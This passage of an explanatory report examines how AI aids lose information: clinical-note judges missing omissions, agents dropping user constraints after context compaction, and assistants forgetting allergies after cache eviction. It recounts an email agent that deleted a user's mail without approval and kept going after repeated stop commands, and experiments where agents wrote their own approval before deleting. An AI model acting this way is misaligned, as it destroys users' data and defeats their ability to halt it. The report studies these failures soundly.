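The wording of the judge's instructions had a small effect on detection. Fox and colleagues tested a judge in commercial use whose instructions stated that omissions were not errors. When they deleted that line, its detection rate fell slightly, from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report important missing facts raised the rate to 25.6%, with false alarms steady at 12.1%. That version still scored only 0.56 on the paired measure.

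The researchers also used an optimiser, GEPA, to rewrite the instructions. GEPA tests a prompt on example cases, uses a model to diagnose the errors, and keeps a rewrite if it scores better. One rewrite scored 5.2 percentage points higher than the original on the cases used to select it, but 2.3 points lower on new cases.

### Why an absence is hard for a language model

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, found a similar weakness outside medicine. They gave models a complete poem and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. They repeated the test with number sequences and changes to computer code. The scores combined the share of missing items a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, averaged 69.6%, although the texts were fairly short and it was given both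 versions.

Models had little trouble finding added text. When Fu and colleagues inserted stray lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, three models scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code. Their scores on deletions were on average 56.9% lower. Newer models may well do better, but the difference between the two tasks is hard to attribute to general incompetence.

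Fu and colleagues base their explanation on attention, the mechanism by which these models relate one part of a text to another. For each token, the model computes a query and compares it with the keys of the other tokens it can draw on. The better a key matches, the more its token contributes to the result. An inserted line adds tokens whose keys a query can match, but deleting a line only makes the lines around it adjacent, leaving no key in the edited copy for the missing text.

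To test this, the researchers put a marker wherever they had deleted something, which raised scores by 35.7% on average. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also reveals how many gaps there are and where to look. The deleted line also still has keys in the complete poem, so a model could search the copy for each line of the poem without attending to a gap. Fu and colleagues suspect that models allowed to reason try something like this, because they often write several times more text than the poem contains. However, reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% in these tests.

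A judge of clinical notes can go through the source item by item to check whether each one appears in the note. It can't use markers that show where facts were left out, because anyone who knew where to put them would already know what was missing.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

Fox and colleagues built a system that works this way. One model lists the important facts in the transcript without access to the note. Another removes doubtful or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. A judge model then checks the note for each fact. This replaces the general question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", which give the model something definite to search for.

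A simpler version of the system, without the grading, scored 0.79 on the paired measure for missing facts. To see which part of the method mattered, the researchers gave an ordinary judge a list of facts but still asked for a single overall score. The list raised the judge's result on the same notes from 0.57 to 0.63. So the list accounts for about a third of the improvement, and answering separately for each fact accounts for the rest.

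Averaging those answers nearly hides a missing fact, because one missing fact among 38 lowers the average by less than three points. Clean notes averaged 95.3% and flawed ones 92.9%. The researchers got much better results by flagging a note if any critical fact was absent. Over the full set of notes, this rule detected 24.6% of those with a missing fact, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%.

One of the optimiser's prompts had also told the judge to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but it did poorly at first because the judge had no room to carry out the steps. With that room, the prompt detected 36.9% of the flawed notes at a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. It costs about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents for the fact-by-fact system. But it returns only a score, while the fact-by-fact system names the missing fact.

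Both methods almost always miss an omission when the fact still appears elsewhere in the note. Of the 57 notes of this kind, the fact-by-fact rule flagged none and the single prompt flagged four. These omissions can matter even though the information is still in the note, because the remaining mention was nearly always under a different heading. A doctor in a hurry may miss a penicillin allergy that is absent from the allergy section and appears only in the reasoning behind last month's prescription.

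The fact-by-fact system is also poor at spotting invented content, because adding a false sentence doesn't remove any true ones. A clinic that used it would need another way to check accuracy.

These results call for some caution because the researchers work at Composo, a company that sells tools for evaluating AI, and designed the fact-by-fact system themselves. The system also closely resembles the way they built the test, which might have given it an advantage. They respond that a crude checking recipe with different prompts did about as well on the paired measure. They also report that a physician reviewed ten of the 35 notes on which their system and an ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with their system every time. That physician was the paper's lead author, though he didn't know which judge had said what.

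The same physician blindly re-graded ten facts that the system had treated as critical, and agreed on only one. After reviewing them again with more context, he agreed on six, and he considered all ten clinically important. To their credit, Fox and colleagues report these disagreements and the near-chance result of their own commercial judge, and they have released the benchmark and prompts. The work most needs a test on missing facts that independent doctors have identified.

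### A thousand notes

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 AI-written notes and 154 of them lack a fact, the rate in *One note in three*. A judge with detection rate d and false-alarm rate f correctly flags 154 × d of those notes and wrongly flags 846 × f of the others.

Fox and colleagues measured both rates on their constructed notes and on 261 real notes from the commercial scribes. The last row uses a stricter threshold that they derived from those same real notes, so its results may look slightly better than they would on new notes.

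| Method (detection rate, false-alarm rate) | Correct flags | Flawed notes missed | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact by fact, constructed notes (24.6%, 2.7%) | 38 | 116 | 23 | 62% |
| Single prompt, constructed notes (36.9%, 6.2%) | 57 | 97 | 52 | 52% |
| Fact by fact, real notes (51.7%, 22.4%) | 80 | 74 | 190 | 30% |
| Single prompt, real notes (85.1%, 44.2%) | 131 | 23 | 374 | 26% |
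| Single prompt, real notes, stricter threshold (32.2%, 5.2%) | 50 | 104 | 44 | 53% |

On real notes, both methods catch far more missing facts, but most of their flags are false alarms. A clinic that chose a method based on the constructed notes would expect about 61 flags from the fact-by-fact system but get 270.

This is probably because real notes are less complete overall. Each constructed note lacked one fact by design, and the fact-by-fact system judged 1.1 facts absent per constructed note, compared with 2.0 per real note.

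For the same reason, the false-alarm rates on real notes are upper bounds. The researchers counted a flag as false if their strict panel had not confirmed a failure in the note, but some of those notes probably lack something a doctor would want. If half of the fact-by-fact system's 190 false flags pointed to real gaps, 65% of its flags would be correct instead of 30%. Some of the 846 notes have other kinds of failure. The researchers left these notes out when they measured false alarms, so the table is based on the assumption that judges flag them as often as sound notes.

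A flag that names the missing fact should be much quicker to check than one that requires rereading the whole note. In simulations that *For the record* cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, rereading the 505 notes flagged by the single prompt would take 38 hours, about half the time needed for all 1,000. The fact-by-fact system flagged 45 real notes that had a confirmed missing fact, and it appeared to name the right fact in 34 of them.

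Bedi and colleagues' tool, CARE, highlights sentences in the source that seem important and are absent from the summary. They set its thresholds on sample documents so that, on average, it should miss no more than a chosen share of these sentences. With that limit at 15%, it found roughly nine out of ten. But on long documents it highlighted between 62% and 72% of the source, so a doctor would still have to reread most of it.

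In the trial, CARE raised the share of missing facts that clinicians themselves found from 50.4% to 60.3%, with no increase in review time. The figure for assisted review was 79.0%, which appears to include facts that the tool highlighted but the clinicians didn't pick up. If so, clinicians overlooked nearly a fifth of the missing facts even though the tool had highlighted them.

A judge could cause doctors to miss more facts if they read less carefully when it flags nothing, as some mammogram readers did when the software showed no prompt. Suppose doctors reading without a judge would find the missing fact in half of the 154 notes, or 77. The fact-by-fact system, at its rates on constructed notes, would flag 38 of the 154. If doctors fix all 38 and still find the missing fact in half of the other 116, the total rises to 96. But if they find it in fewer than about a third of the 116, they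 do worse than they would have without the judge. A clinic could test how well its doctors check unflagged notes by removing a fact from a few of them and seeing whether anyone notices before the notes reach patients' records.

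## The email agent that lost an instruction

A doctor who reviews an AI-written note can correct it before it enters the patient's record, but an AI agent may act before any review. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It started deleting them without waiting. She blamed compaction, in which a shorter summary replaces a long conversation.

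### What happened to the inbox

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model operate a person's email, calendar and other services. Yue ran it on a Mac mini and messaged it from her phone. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she gave it one more inbox to check. She asked it what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

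Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes her screenshots. The agent's commands appeared in the chat as it ran them, one with the comment "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15". At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept running commands, so she ran to the Mac mini and shut it down. She had noticed the damage from the visible commands, without any warning that the agent had lost an instruction.

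It isn't clear how much she lost. Fortune (2026) reported that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but in a later message the agent mentioned "hundreds of emails", some of which it had archived rather than trashed.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she had become overconfident. But if the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, she could not have learned from it what compaction would do.

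*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a speaker at Mobile World Congress asking how anyone else could delegate safely if Meta's "head of AI safety" had trouble. Yue's job is probably less relevant than it sounds, because expertise in alignment doesn't help anyone predict when a particular program is about to summarise its conversation.

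### Whether compaction was the cause

The screenshots are good evidence that the agent acted without approval and carried on after Yue objected. The explanation comes from Yue, who wrote that her real inbox was "too huge and triggered compaction", during which the agent lost her instruction. The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* gives the same cause, based on her account.

Yue wasn't sure this was the whole story. When someone suggested that other instructions had told the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, but added, "Maybe I missed something". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes the post.

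Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* reports that she later asked the agent whether it remembered being told to wait, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question had just repeated the instruction, so a language model could have given this answer whether or not the original instruction was still in its context. The answer therefore doesn't rule out her explanation, although it seems to contradict it.

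Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent carried on after messages that Yue had sent only a minute or two earlier. The messages may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. Either way, the incident probably involved two failures: a lost instruction and a stop command that didn't work. A working stop command would have limited the damage whatever the cause.

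### A reconstruction with 460 emails

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Zhiqi Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could cause this kind of outcome. Their agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download and run. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails, mostly from a public archive of Enron staff email. They asked it to suggest deletions from the whole inbox and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Its delete function worked without separate approval.

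The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the researchers triggered compaction when the conversation passed 100,000. The model summarised the conversation using the Pi prompt, the summary instructions that OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then told the agent to continue, but never authorised a deletion. The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going", which gave 100 sessions.

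The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions:

| | Emails deleted | No emails deleted | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction missing from the summary | 28 | 47 | 75 |
| Instruction kept in the summary | 2 | 23 | 25 |
| All sessions | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The instruction disappeared from most summaries even though the Pi prompt has a section for the user's "Constraints & Preferences". The prompt allows "(none)" as an entry there, and a mistaken "(none)" looks the same as a correct one, much like the false zeros in the child-welfare tool. In one session, the summary changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

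A user who saw no deletions would have learned very little about whether the agent still had the instruction to wait. The instruction was missing in 75% of all sessions and in 67% of those without deletions (47 of 70). The route with no ferry poses the same problem. The original task was only to suggest deletions, so an agent could behave correctly even after losing the instruction. Some of the 47 sessions might also have gone wrong if they had continued, but the researchers stopped each one when the context filled up again or earlier.

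Five sessions share each summary, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of sessions. The 25 sessions that kept the instruction come from only five summaries, and the 100 sessions without early deletions come from 20 runs. Even if the agent deleted emails before compaction in 14% of runs, there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no early deletions in 20 runs. The experiment supports Yue's explanation as plausible, but the 30% is a rough estimate. Because a script played the user, the experiment can't show how many people would have noticed the problem before losing any emails.

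Wang and colleagues also repeated the 100 continuations with the instruction restated in the first message after the summary. This reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete function at the same time, and eventually deleted eight emails.

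Restating an instruction is therefore worthwhile, but it is not enough to protect anything important. The user also has to know when to restate it, which is difficult if the program doesn't show when compaction happens.

### How ConPact works

The inbox experiment tested one instruction. For a broader test, Wang and colleagues built ConPact, which uses 15 side constraints, three of each kind:

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
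|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant does | Draft emails but never send them |
| Information | What it reads or passes on | Don't put my phone number in any file |
| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

The researchers planted each constraint in long conversation histories and had a model or other program shorten the histories. These were real chats with ChatGPT, records of agents using tools, and research sessions in which an agent worked alone after a single request. Most were about 100,000 tokens long. The researchers varied where the constraint appeared and whether it began with a phrase such as "This is an important constraint" or "For the rest of this session".

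They then measured retention and compliance. Retention is the share of cases in which the constraint still appears in the shortened text, even if paraphrased. GPT-5.4 judged each case, and a human who checked 50 of them agreed every time. To measure compliance, the researchers gave a model the shortened text, a new request and two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint. For example, if the constraint was to draft emails without sending them, the request might be to tell Sarah that the user will be late, and the two responses would be to show a draft or to send the email.

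With only two options, a model will often choose the right one by accident. The researchers corrected for this with a measure they call effective retention:

ER = (compliance after compaction − compliance without the constraint) / (best possible compliance − compliance without the constraint)

"Compliance without the constraint" is the agent's compliance when given the full history from before the constraint was planted. "Best possible compliance" is its compliance when the constraint is added directly after the summary.

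For example, gpt-oss-120b summarized the tool-use histories with the Pi prompt. Compliance was 60.7% with those summaries, 46.1% without the constraint and 98.4% at best. The summaries therefore kept 14.6 of a possible 52.3 percentage points, an effective retention of about 28%. The raw 60.7% overstates how many constraints still had an effect, because the model chose the compliant option almost half the time when it had never seen them.

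Very low effective retention scores mean little, since methods that kept almost none of the constraints still scored up to 8%. This may be because shortening a history changes which option the model picks by default.

### How many constraints survived

The methods kept 17% of the constraints on average, but their results varied widely. One method keeps only the last five turns, so it almost always drops a constraint from the first message. GPT-5.4-mini, the only commercial model that the researchers tested as a summariser, kept about half of the constraints. Without it, the average falls to 6%.

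| Share of constraints kept (%) | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns only | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini was tested on histories of 220,000 tokens and on fewer cases, so its results aren't directly comparable with the other models' results. With the Pi prompt, it kept nearly every constraint in the research sessions but hardly any in the chats.

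The chats are the least realistic of the three. The researchers made each long history by joining an average of 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably treat a condition from the first conversation as expired dozens of conversations later. Wang and colleagues respond that constraints also disappeared from the 100,000-token research sessions, which they hadn't joined together. That is a fair answer for the downloadable models, but GPT-5.4-mini's 98% suggests that a better model with suitable instructions may lose few constraints in a single coherent task.

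So the 17% figure is a poor guide to what customers of a commercial assistant should expect. For example, the researchers used Anthropic's published summary prompt but didn't test it with Claude.

Models also break constraints when their history hasn't been compacted. In the multiple-choice test on tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b complied only 65% of the time when it had the entire history, including the constraint. Two smaller models complied about as often with the full history as they did when the constraint wasn't there, and they did better with a summary.

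The effect of compaction was much clearer when gpt-oss-120b could write its own replies and call tools, which is closer to real use. On six of the constraints, compliance fell from 73% with the full history to 32% after compaction, close to the 28% measured without the constraint.

### Length, position and wording

Retention reached about 90% on tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens and fell as the histories got longer. The summaries hardly grew with the histories. With the Pi prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote an average of 533 tokens about a 10,000-token history and 631 about a 100,000-token one. It had to cover far more material in almost the same space, which left less room for any single line from the user.

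Constraints near the end survived more often. These are the results for gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool-use histories:

| Where the constraint appears | Kept, 50,000 tokens | Kept, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle | 70% | 57% |
| Last user message | 81% | 80% |

Wang and colleagues think this happens because the request for a summary comes at the end of the history, so late constraints are closer to it. The table supports this explanation. Halving the history brings early constraints much closer to the request but hardly moves late ones, and retention improved more for the early ones.

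With the same model and prompt, marking a constraint as important also raised retention on the longer histories, from 24% to 38%. Saying that it applied for the rest of the session had a similar effect, but using both phrases did no better than using one. In the chats, repeating the constraint in up to about ten messages helped, and the benefit levelled off by 30. Few people would repeat themselves that often to an assistant that seemed to be following instructions.

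The models lost constraints of every kind. The downloadable models preserved preferences most often and process instructions least often, but even the best combination of model and prompt preserved preferences only 36% of the time.

### Constraints that people really wrote

Planted constraints could be unusually easy to lose because the rest of the history is unrelated to them. Wang and colleagues therefore also collected 126 constraints from GitHub, where people report software bugs and request changes. One person, for example, had asked for certain error messages to be ignored. A coding agent had already worked on each request with its constraint in place.

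The best method kept 28.6% of these constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%. This was far more than in the planted tests, because agents sometimes repeated the constraint as they worked. The comparison didn't include GPT-5.4-mini.

Losing these constraints often made no visible difference. Compliance was 80% to 86% with every method, including one that kept fewer than 1% of the constraints. Adding the constraint back after the summary raised compliance to 93% to 98%. Many of the constraints probably required something that a competent programmer would do anyway, or that the agent's earlier work already reflected. This limits the harm, but it also means a developer could use such an agent for a long time before discovering that it loses instructions.

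### Summaries of summaries

An agent that works for days may compact its conversation repeatedly, so that each new summary draws on the previous one. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, placed 20 project decisions in an 88-turn conversation and summarised it three times, with more work in between. On average over five runs, 91% of the decisions were intact after the first round, 62% after the second and 46% after the third.

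They chose decisions that differed from common practice, such as allowing seven retries after a failure instead of three. When the summary left one out, the model went back to the usual choice with no sign of doubt. Three retries would look sensible to anyone who didn't know that the team had tested the setting and chosen seven.

In a separate test, Zahn and Chana compressed 2,000 facts about drugs and asked a model about some of them. When a fact was missing, the model said it didn't have it. That kind of loss is easier to discover because the user asks for the fact directly, whereas people rarely ask an assistant whether it still has an instruction they believe it is following.

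ConPact reported much lower figures than the 91% found here after one round, but it also found retention of around 90% on its shortest tool-use histories. The conversation here was short too, at about 23,000 characters, or roughly 6,000 tokens.

The exact percentages deserve some caution because Zahn and Chana are promoting their own storage method, and their results on facts vary a lot between tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recalled 40% of facts after 37-fold compression in one test, but none after fivefold compression in another. In that second test, Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 also recalled less than half after fivefold compression, which suggests that the most capable commercial models lose details too, though the test covered facts rather than constraints.

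The two studies leave developers with a dilemma. ConPact suggests compacting while the history is short, but that means compacting more times in a long session. Neither study measured which effect is larger.

### Keeping instructions on a separate list

A simple remedy is to tell the summariser to preserve every lasting instruction. When Wang and colleagues added this request to Anthropic's prompt, retention in the chats rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3, a smaller model.

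Keeping lasting instructions on a separate list worked much better than relying on the summary to preserve them. A small model reads each message from the user as it arrives and copies any lasting instruction onto the list. After each compaction, the software adds the list to the summary. Since the list never goes through the summariser, nothing on it gets dropped when the history is long. The list contained 90% of the constraints from the chats, 94% from the tool-use histories and 95% from the research sessions. Compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

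The method may do less well with ordinary requests. The planted constraints were worded to apply for the rest of the session, which is what the small model is meant to pick out. Its prompt tells it to skip instructions that concern only the current task and to leave out anything doubtful. Yue's request to wait was attached to one task, checking one inbox, so the model might well have skipped it. The list also did worst on action constraints, which stop an agent from sending or deleting things, and missed about 12% of them.

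Zahn and Chana instead store each decision in a database under its subject, such as the choice of caching software. All 20 decisions survived because nobody summarises the database. But the agent must look up each decision at the right moment, and in their tests one lookup in five failed when the question used unusual wording. A list that the software always adds doesn't depend on a lookup, but it could become unwieldy over a long project and needs a way to remove instructions that the user has cancelled.

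After the incident, Yue's agent said it had saved a rule about getting approval in a memory file. This is a similar idea, but it works only if the software gives the model the file whenever it's needed and the model follows the rule. The 13 sessions with deletions after a restated instruction show that a model can break a rule even when it is in the model's context.

For actions that are hard to undo, it would be safer to take the decision away from the model. If the email software itself held every deletion until the user pressed a button, a lost instruction would lead to an unexpected request for approval instead of missing emails. This works for deleting and sending, which software can easily block, but not for an instruction such as "check the original source first". It also needs careful design, because a person who has to approve hundreds of deletions one at a time may soon approve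 them without reading.

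## The personal assistant that forgot an allergy

The email agent lost its instruction when a summary replaced the conversation. An assistant can also save space by deleting parts of the model's internal record of a conversation, which leaves no summary for anyone to read. *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who mentions on Monday that penicillin gives them a rash. The assistant then compresses its memory, and on Friday the user asks what to take for a sinus infection.

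### What the cache holds

A language model computes a key and a value for each token. It uses keys to relate tokens to one another, and values hold the information each token contributes. Recomputing the keys and values for old messages would be slow, so the software stores them in a key-value cache. The cache consists of numbers, so a user can't read it to check whether the allergy is there.

The cache grows with every message. For the model that Zhu and colleagues used, each token takes up 56 kilobytes. They estimate that a month of conversation comes to 100,000 tokens, or 5.7 gigabytes, while the model itself can fit into 3.8 gigabytes. That is a lot for a phone, where developers want to run personal assistants for privacy. Deleting 80% of the cache can also make replies up to 2.4 times faster.

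An eviction policy is a rule for what to delete. One policy, StreamingLLM, keeps the start of the conversation and the latest messages. H2O keeps the parts that have received the most attention from other tokens over the whole conversation. SnapKV keeps the parts that receive the most attention from the last few dozen tokens.

### Tests that gave away the question

Earlier tests, which suggested that a good policy could keep important facts in a fifth of the cache, usually put the conversation and the final question into one prompt before compressing it. SnapKV scores importance from the end of the prompt. In those prompts the end was the question, so SnapKV could use the question to decide which parts of the conversation to discard.

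To remove this advantage, Zhu and colleagues compressed each conversation before adding the question. They wrote 100 conversations of 30 exchanges, mostly everyday requests about reminders, shopping and the weather. In each one, the user mentions two important facts, such as a drug allergy, a medication or an emergency contact. An answer counted as correct if it contained the planted name or word. Each policy kept 20% of the cache:

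| Policy | Facts recalled, question visible | Facts recalled, question hidden |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 96% | 97% |
| SnapKV | 83% | 1% |
| H2O | 8.5% | 0% |
| StreamingLLM | 5.5% | 0% |

Under two other policies, the model also recalled nothing once the question was hidden. It could answer with the full cache, so deletion caused the failures.

Other researchers had found the same flaw in the tests. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings*, credit the warning to an earlier benchmark, SCBench, and measure the effect. When SnapKV had access to the question, it scored an average of 13 percentage points higher than the best of three crude rules, one of which deletes at random. Without the question, it scored an average of 7 points lower.

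### Seven places for the allergy

The software divides the cache into blocks of eight tokens. A typical test conversation has about 161 blocks, so a 20% budget keeps 32. The opening of the conversation and the latest messages take up about 25 of these automatically, which leaves about seven for everything else the user has said.

H2O ranked the blocks containing the fact between 16th and 59th. That is better than most of the conversation, but not good enough for seven places. With a larger budget, more of the fact survives:

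| Budget | Blocks kept | Places left after the reserved blocks | Facts recalled with H2O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | 7 | 0% |
| 40% | 64 | 39 | 43% |
| 60% | 96 | 71 | 80% |
| 80% | 128 | 103 | 96.5% |

At 60%, a block ranked 59th would be kept, yet a fifth of the facts were still missing, so the fact must have ranked lower in some conversations. By 80%, recall is nearly back to normal, but compression saves little.

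Zhu and colleagues blame the budget more than the policy. Their conclusion may partly reflect how short their conversations were, at about 1,300 tokens. The reserved blocks took up 16% of the conversation, which was most of the 20% budget. In a month-long cache of 100,000 tokens, the same 25 blocks would take up only 0.2%, leaving nearly the whole budget for other blocks. If the allergy kept the same relative rank, H2O's result might be closer to the 40% row of the table than to the 20% row. But a real assistant would probably reserve more space for recent messages and delete blocks repeatedly as the conversation grew, and any of those deletions could remove the allergy.

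Some policies that Zhu and colleagues didn't test may also do better. KeyDiff keeps the tokens whose keys differ most from the average and doesn't use the question. In the audit by Luo and colleagues, it beat the crude rules in 31 of 36 comparisons with the question hidden. On one task, finding planted facts, it scored 66% with nine tenths of the cache removed, while SnapKV scored 8%. But the filler text in that task was repetitive, which makes unusual facts stand out, and KeyDiff's lead shrank or disappeared on ordinary prose. An allergy mentioned among shopping lists may not stand out much either.

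Training can help too. *RestoreKV* (2026) adds a small trained component that condenses some of the information before it is deleted. On a standard test with a 5% budget, it raised the score of an existing method from 38 to 73. The near-total loss that Zhu and colleagues found with the simple policies they tested therefore doesn't apply to every way of compressing a cache.

### Asking for the fact again

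More encouragingly, the assistant asked the user for the missing information in 196 of 198 failures (99%), with replies such as "Could you clarify any allergies you have?" It never named a different drug or contact.

On the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, the GPS receiver replaced the missing position with a plausible estimate. Here, a user who remembers mentioning the allergy has a sign, when it matters, that the assistant doesn't have it. They can fix the problem by answering, without having to suspect anything or check a separate record.

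But the user still has to know the answer. Zhu and colleagues have in mind assistants for elderly people, among others. Someone who relies on an assistant to keep track of their medicines may be least able to list them. The user may also give an incomplete answer, especially if they assume the question is only meant to confirm information the assistant already has.

The question also doesn't reveal that anything has been lost. Pharmacists ask everyone about allergies, including people who have told them before, so a user could mistake the question for a routine precaution. They would answer "penicillin" and get safe advice about their sinuses, but have no reason to repeat that they take insulin. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking more explicitly, "I have no record of medication allergies, is that right?" This reveals the gap, although a user in a hurry might just say yes.

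Developers may have an incentive to remove these repeated questions. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice assistants, counts asking again for information the user has already given as information loss, in the same category as ignoring a stated constraint. Both are failures of memory, and being asked twice is annoying. But if a developer reduced repeated questions without improving the assistant's memory, the assistant could still forget what the user said, and the user would no longer have the question to alert them.

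The 99% figure also comes from a single small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answering questions in artificial conversations. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the recall test on two other small models, but they used a different set of planted facts. No users took part, so the study doesn't show how many people would answer the assistant's question correctly or realise what it meant.

### When the assistant has no reason to ask

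An assistant will ask about allergies only if it recognises that they matter. This is easy to recognise with antibiotics, but harder with macarons, which contain almond flour. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems that store facts as text and search for relevant ones when the user asks something. One system correctly recalled the user's tree nut allergy when asked about it directly, but recommended macarons when asked for them.

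The search failed because a note about an allergy doesn't resemble a request for a French biscuit. The language model can list the ingredients of macarons, but it receives only the notes that the search selects. The researchers wrote 125 questions of this kind, including whether lilies, which can poison cats, would make a good centrepiece for a cat owner. When the researchers put the relevant fact in the prompt, the same underlying model took account of it in 84% of cases. The best of the six systems did so in 14.4%, although the systems recalled between 76% and 100% of the facts when asked for them directly.

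This makes the most natural check of an assistant's memory less reliable. A user who asks "What am I allergic to?" and gets the right answer learns that the assistant has stored the allergy, but almost nothing about whether it will use that information.

Li and colleagues also tried keeping a short profile of the user permanently in the prompt, which raised the result to 68.8%. But they didn't penalise unnecessary warnings, so an assistant that mentioned the user's allergies in every reply could have scored well.

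An AI can fail to ask about allergies even when they are obviously relevant. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) includes a case in which an AI suggested antidepressants without asking about drug allergies. Losing only part of a user's allergy record could be even harder to notice. If an assistant has kept a user's peanut allergy but lost the one to penicillin, it may not ask about allergies because it already has one on record.

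### Facts kept as text

Zhu and colleagues recommend storing important facts separately as text, which the user can read and correct. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seem to do something similar, adding saved memories to the start of each conversation. The results for compressed caches therefore don't apply directly to these products.

But a text store keeps only what the software selects to save. When Zhu and colleagues prompted their model to extract lasting facts from the conversations, it saved the allergy only 51% of the time. They tried only one prompt, so a better one might improve on this.

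Larger models also have trouble with facts mentioned in passing. In *Know It, Act on It*, Feng, Ma and Chersoni (2026) gave 16 systems 1,000 facts about simulated users, such as a pollen allergy. With the whole history in its context window, Claude 4.6 Sonnet recalled 99% of the facts users stated outright but only 49% of those that came up incidentally, for example in an email the user wanted polished.

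The researchers then set tasks where each fact should have made a difference, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best systems acted on only about two thirds of the facts they could recall, and health facts were among the least used. The researchers examined 722 cases in which one memory system, Mem0, recalled a fact but didn't act on it. Supplying the original conversation fixed 31% of them. Replacing it with a plain statement such as "This user has a pollen allergy" fixed another 53%. So it matters how a system writes a fact down, as well as whether it finds it.

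A fact that nobody asks about can also disappear later. *Causal Memory Policy* (2026) points out that memory stores that delete the least useful notes may remove one because no question has required it yet. A note about a penicillin allergy could easily go unused for years.

Text stores can also contain wrong information, which makes a helpful question less likely. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked memory systems roughly 3,500 questions about simulated users. Depending on the system and the length of the history, 28% to 67% of the answers were correct, 15% to 30% were wrong or invented, and the rest were missing. Wrong or invented answers made up a quarter to a half of all failures, whereas the assistant with the compressed cache never substituted another drug or contact.

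Outdated notes probably explain some of the difference. The systems missed between 34% and 99% of the updates they should have made. If a user's health has worsened but the old note still describes it as good, the assistant can repeat that note and has no obvious reason to ask, whereas it has no note to repeat when the cache block has been deleted.

Having the right fact in the prompt isn't always enough either. *RxEval* (2026), which tests medication choices, reports 137 cases in which two Gemini models chose a drug from the patient's allergy list. The list was in the prompt, but far from the question. Repeating it at the end fixed 117 of the cases, so a medical assistant could add the allergy list automatically whenever someone asks about medicines. That wouldn't help with the macarons, because the software would first have to recognise that a recipe request involves an allergy.

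## Interfaces that show what the aid has and lacks

The assistant with the compressed cache asked about allergies because the user's question concerned a drug. An interface could show a gap even if the assistant doesn't detect that it matters, much as a mode indicator on the *Royal Majesty*'s main console might have done. Designers can warn users about odd inputs, name the facts a model can't see, display an assistant's memory, or list the facts used in a particular answer. Researchers have tested the first two in large experiments, but the evidence on the last two is mostly indirect.

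### A warning about an unusual flat

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether showing people how an aid works helps them see what it ignores. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online, who estimated the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood with a model's help. All participants saw eight facts about each flat, such as its floor area and number of bedrooms. For some, the model used only the floor area and the number of bathrooms, and for others it used all eight facts. Half of the participants also saw the model's formula, while the rest saw only the price it produced.

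The formula added $1,000 for each square foot and $350,000 for each bathroom. This worked well enough for ordinary flats, but the researchers also invented one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, an amount few buyers would pay for them. Neither model took account of the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, and the simpler one didn't use the number of bedrooms, although participants could see it on the screen.

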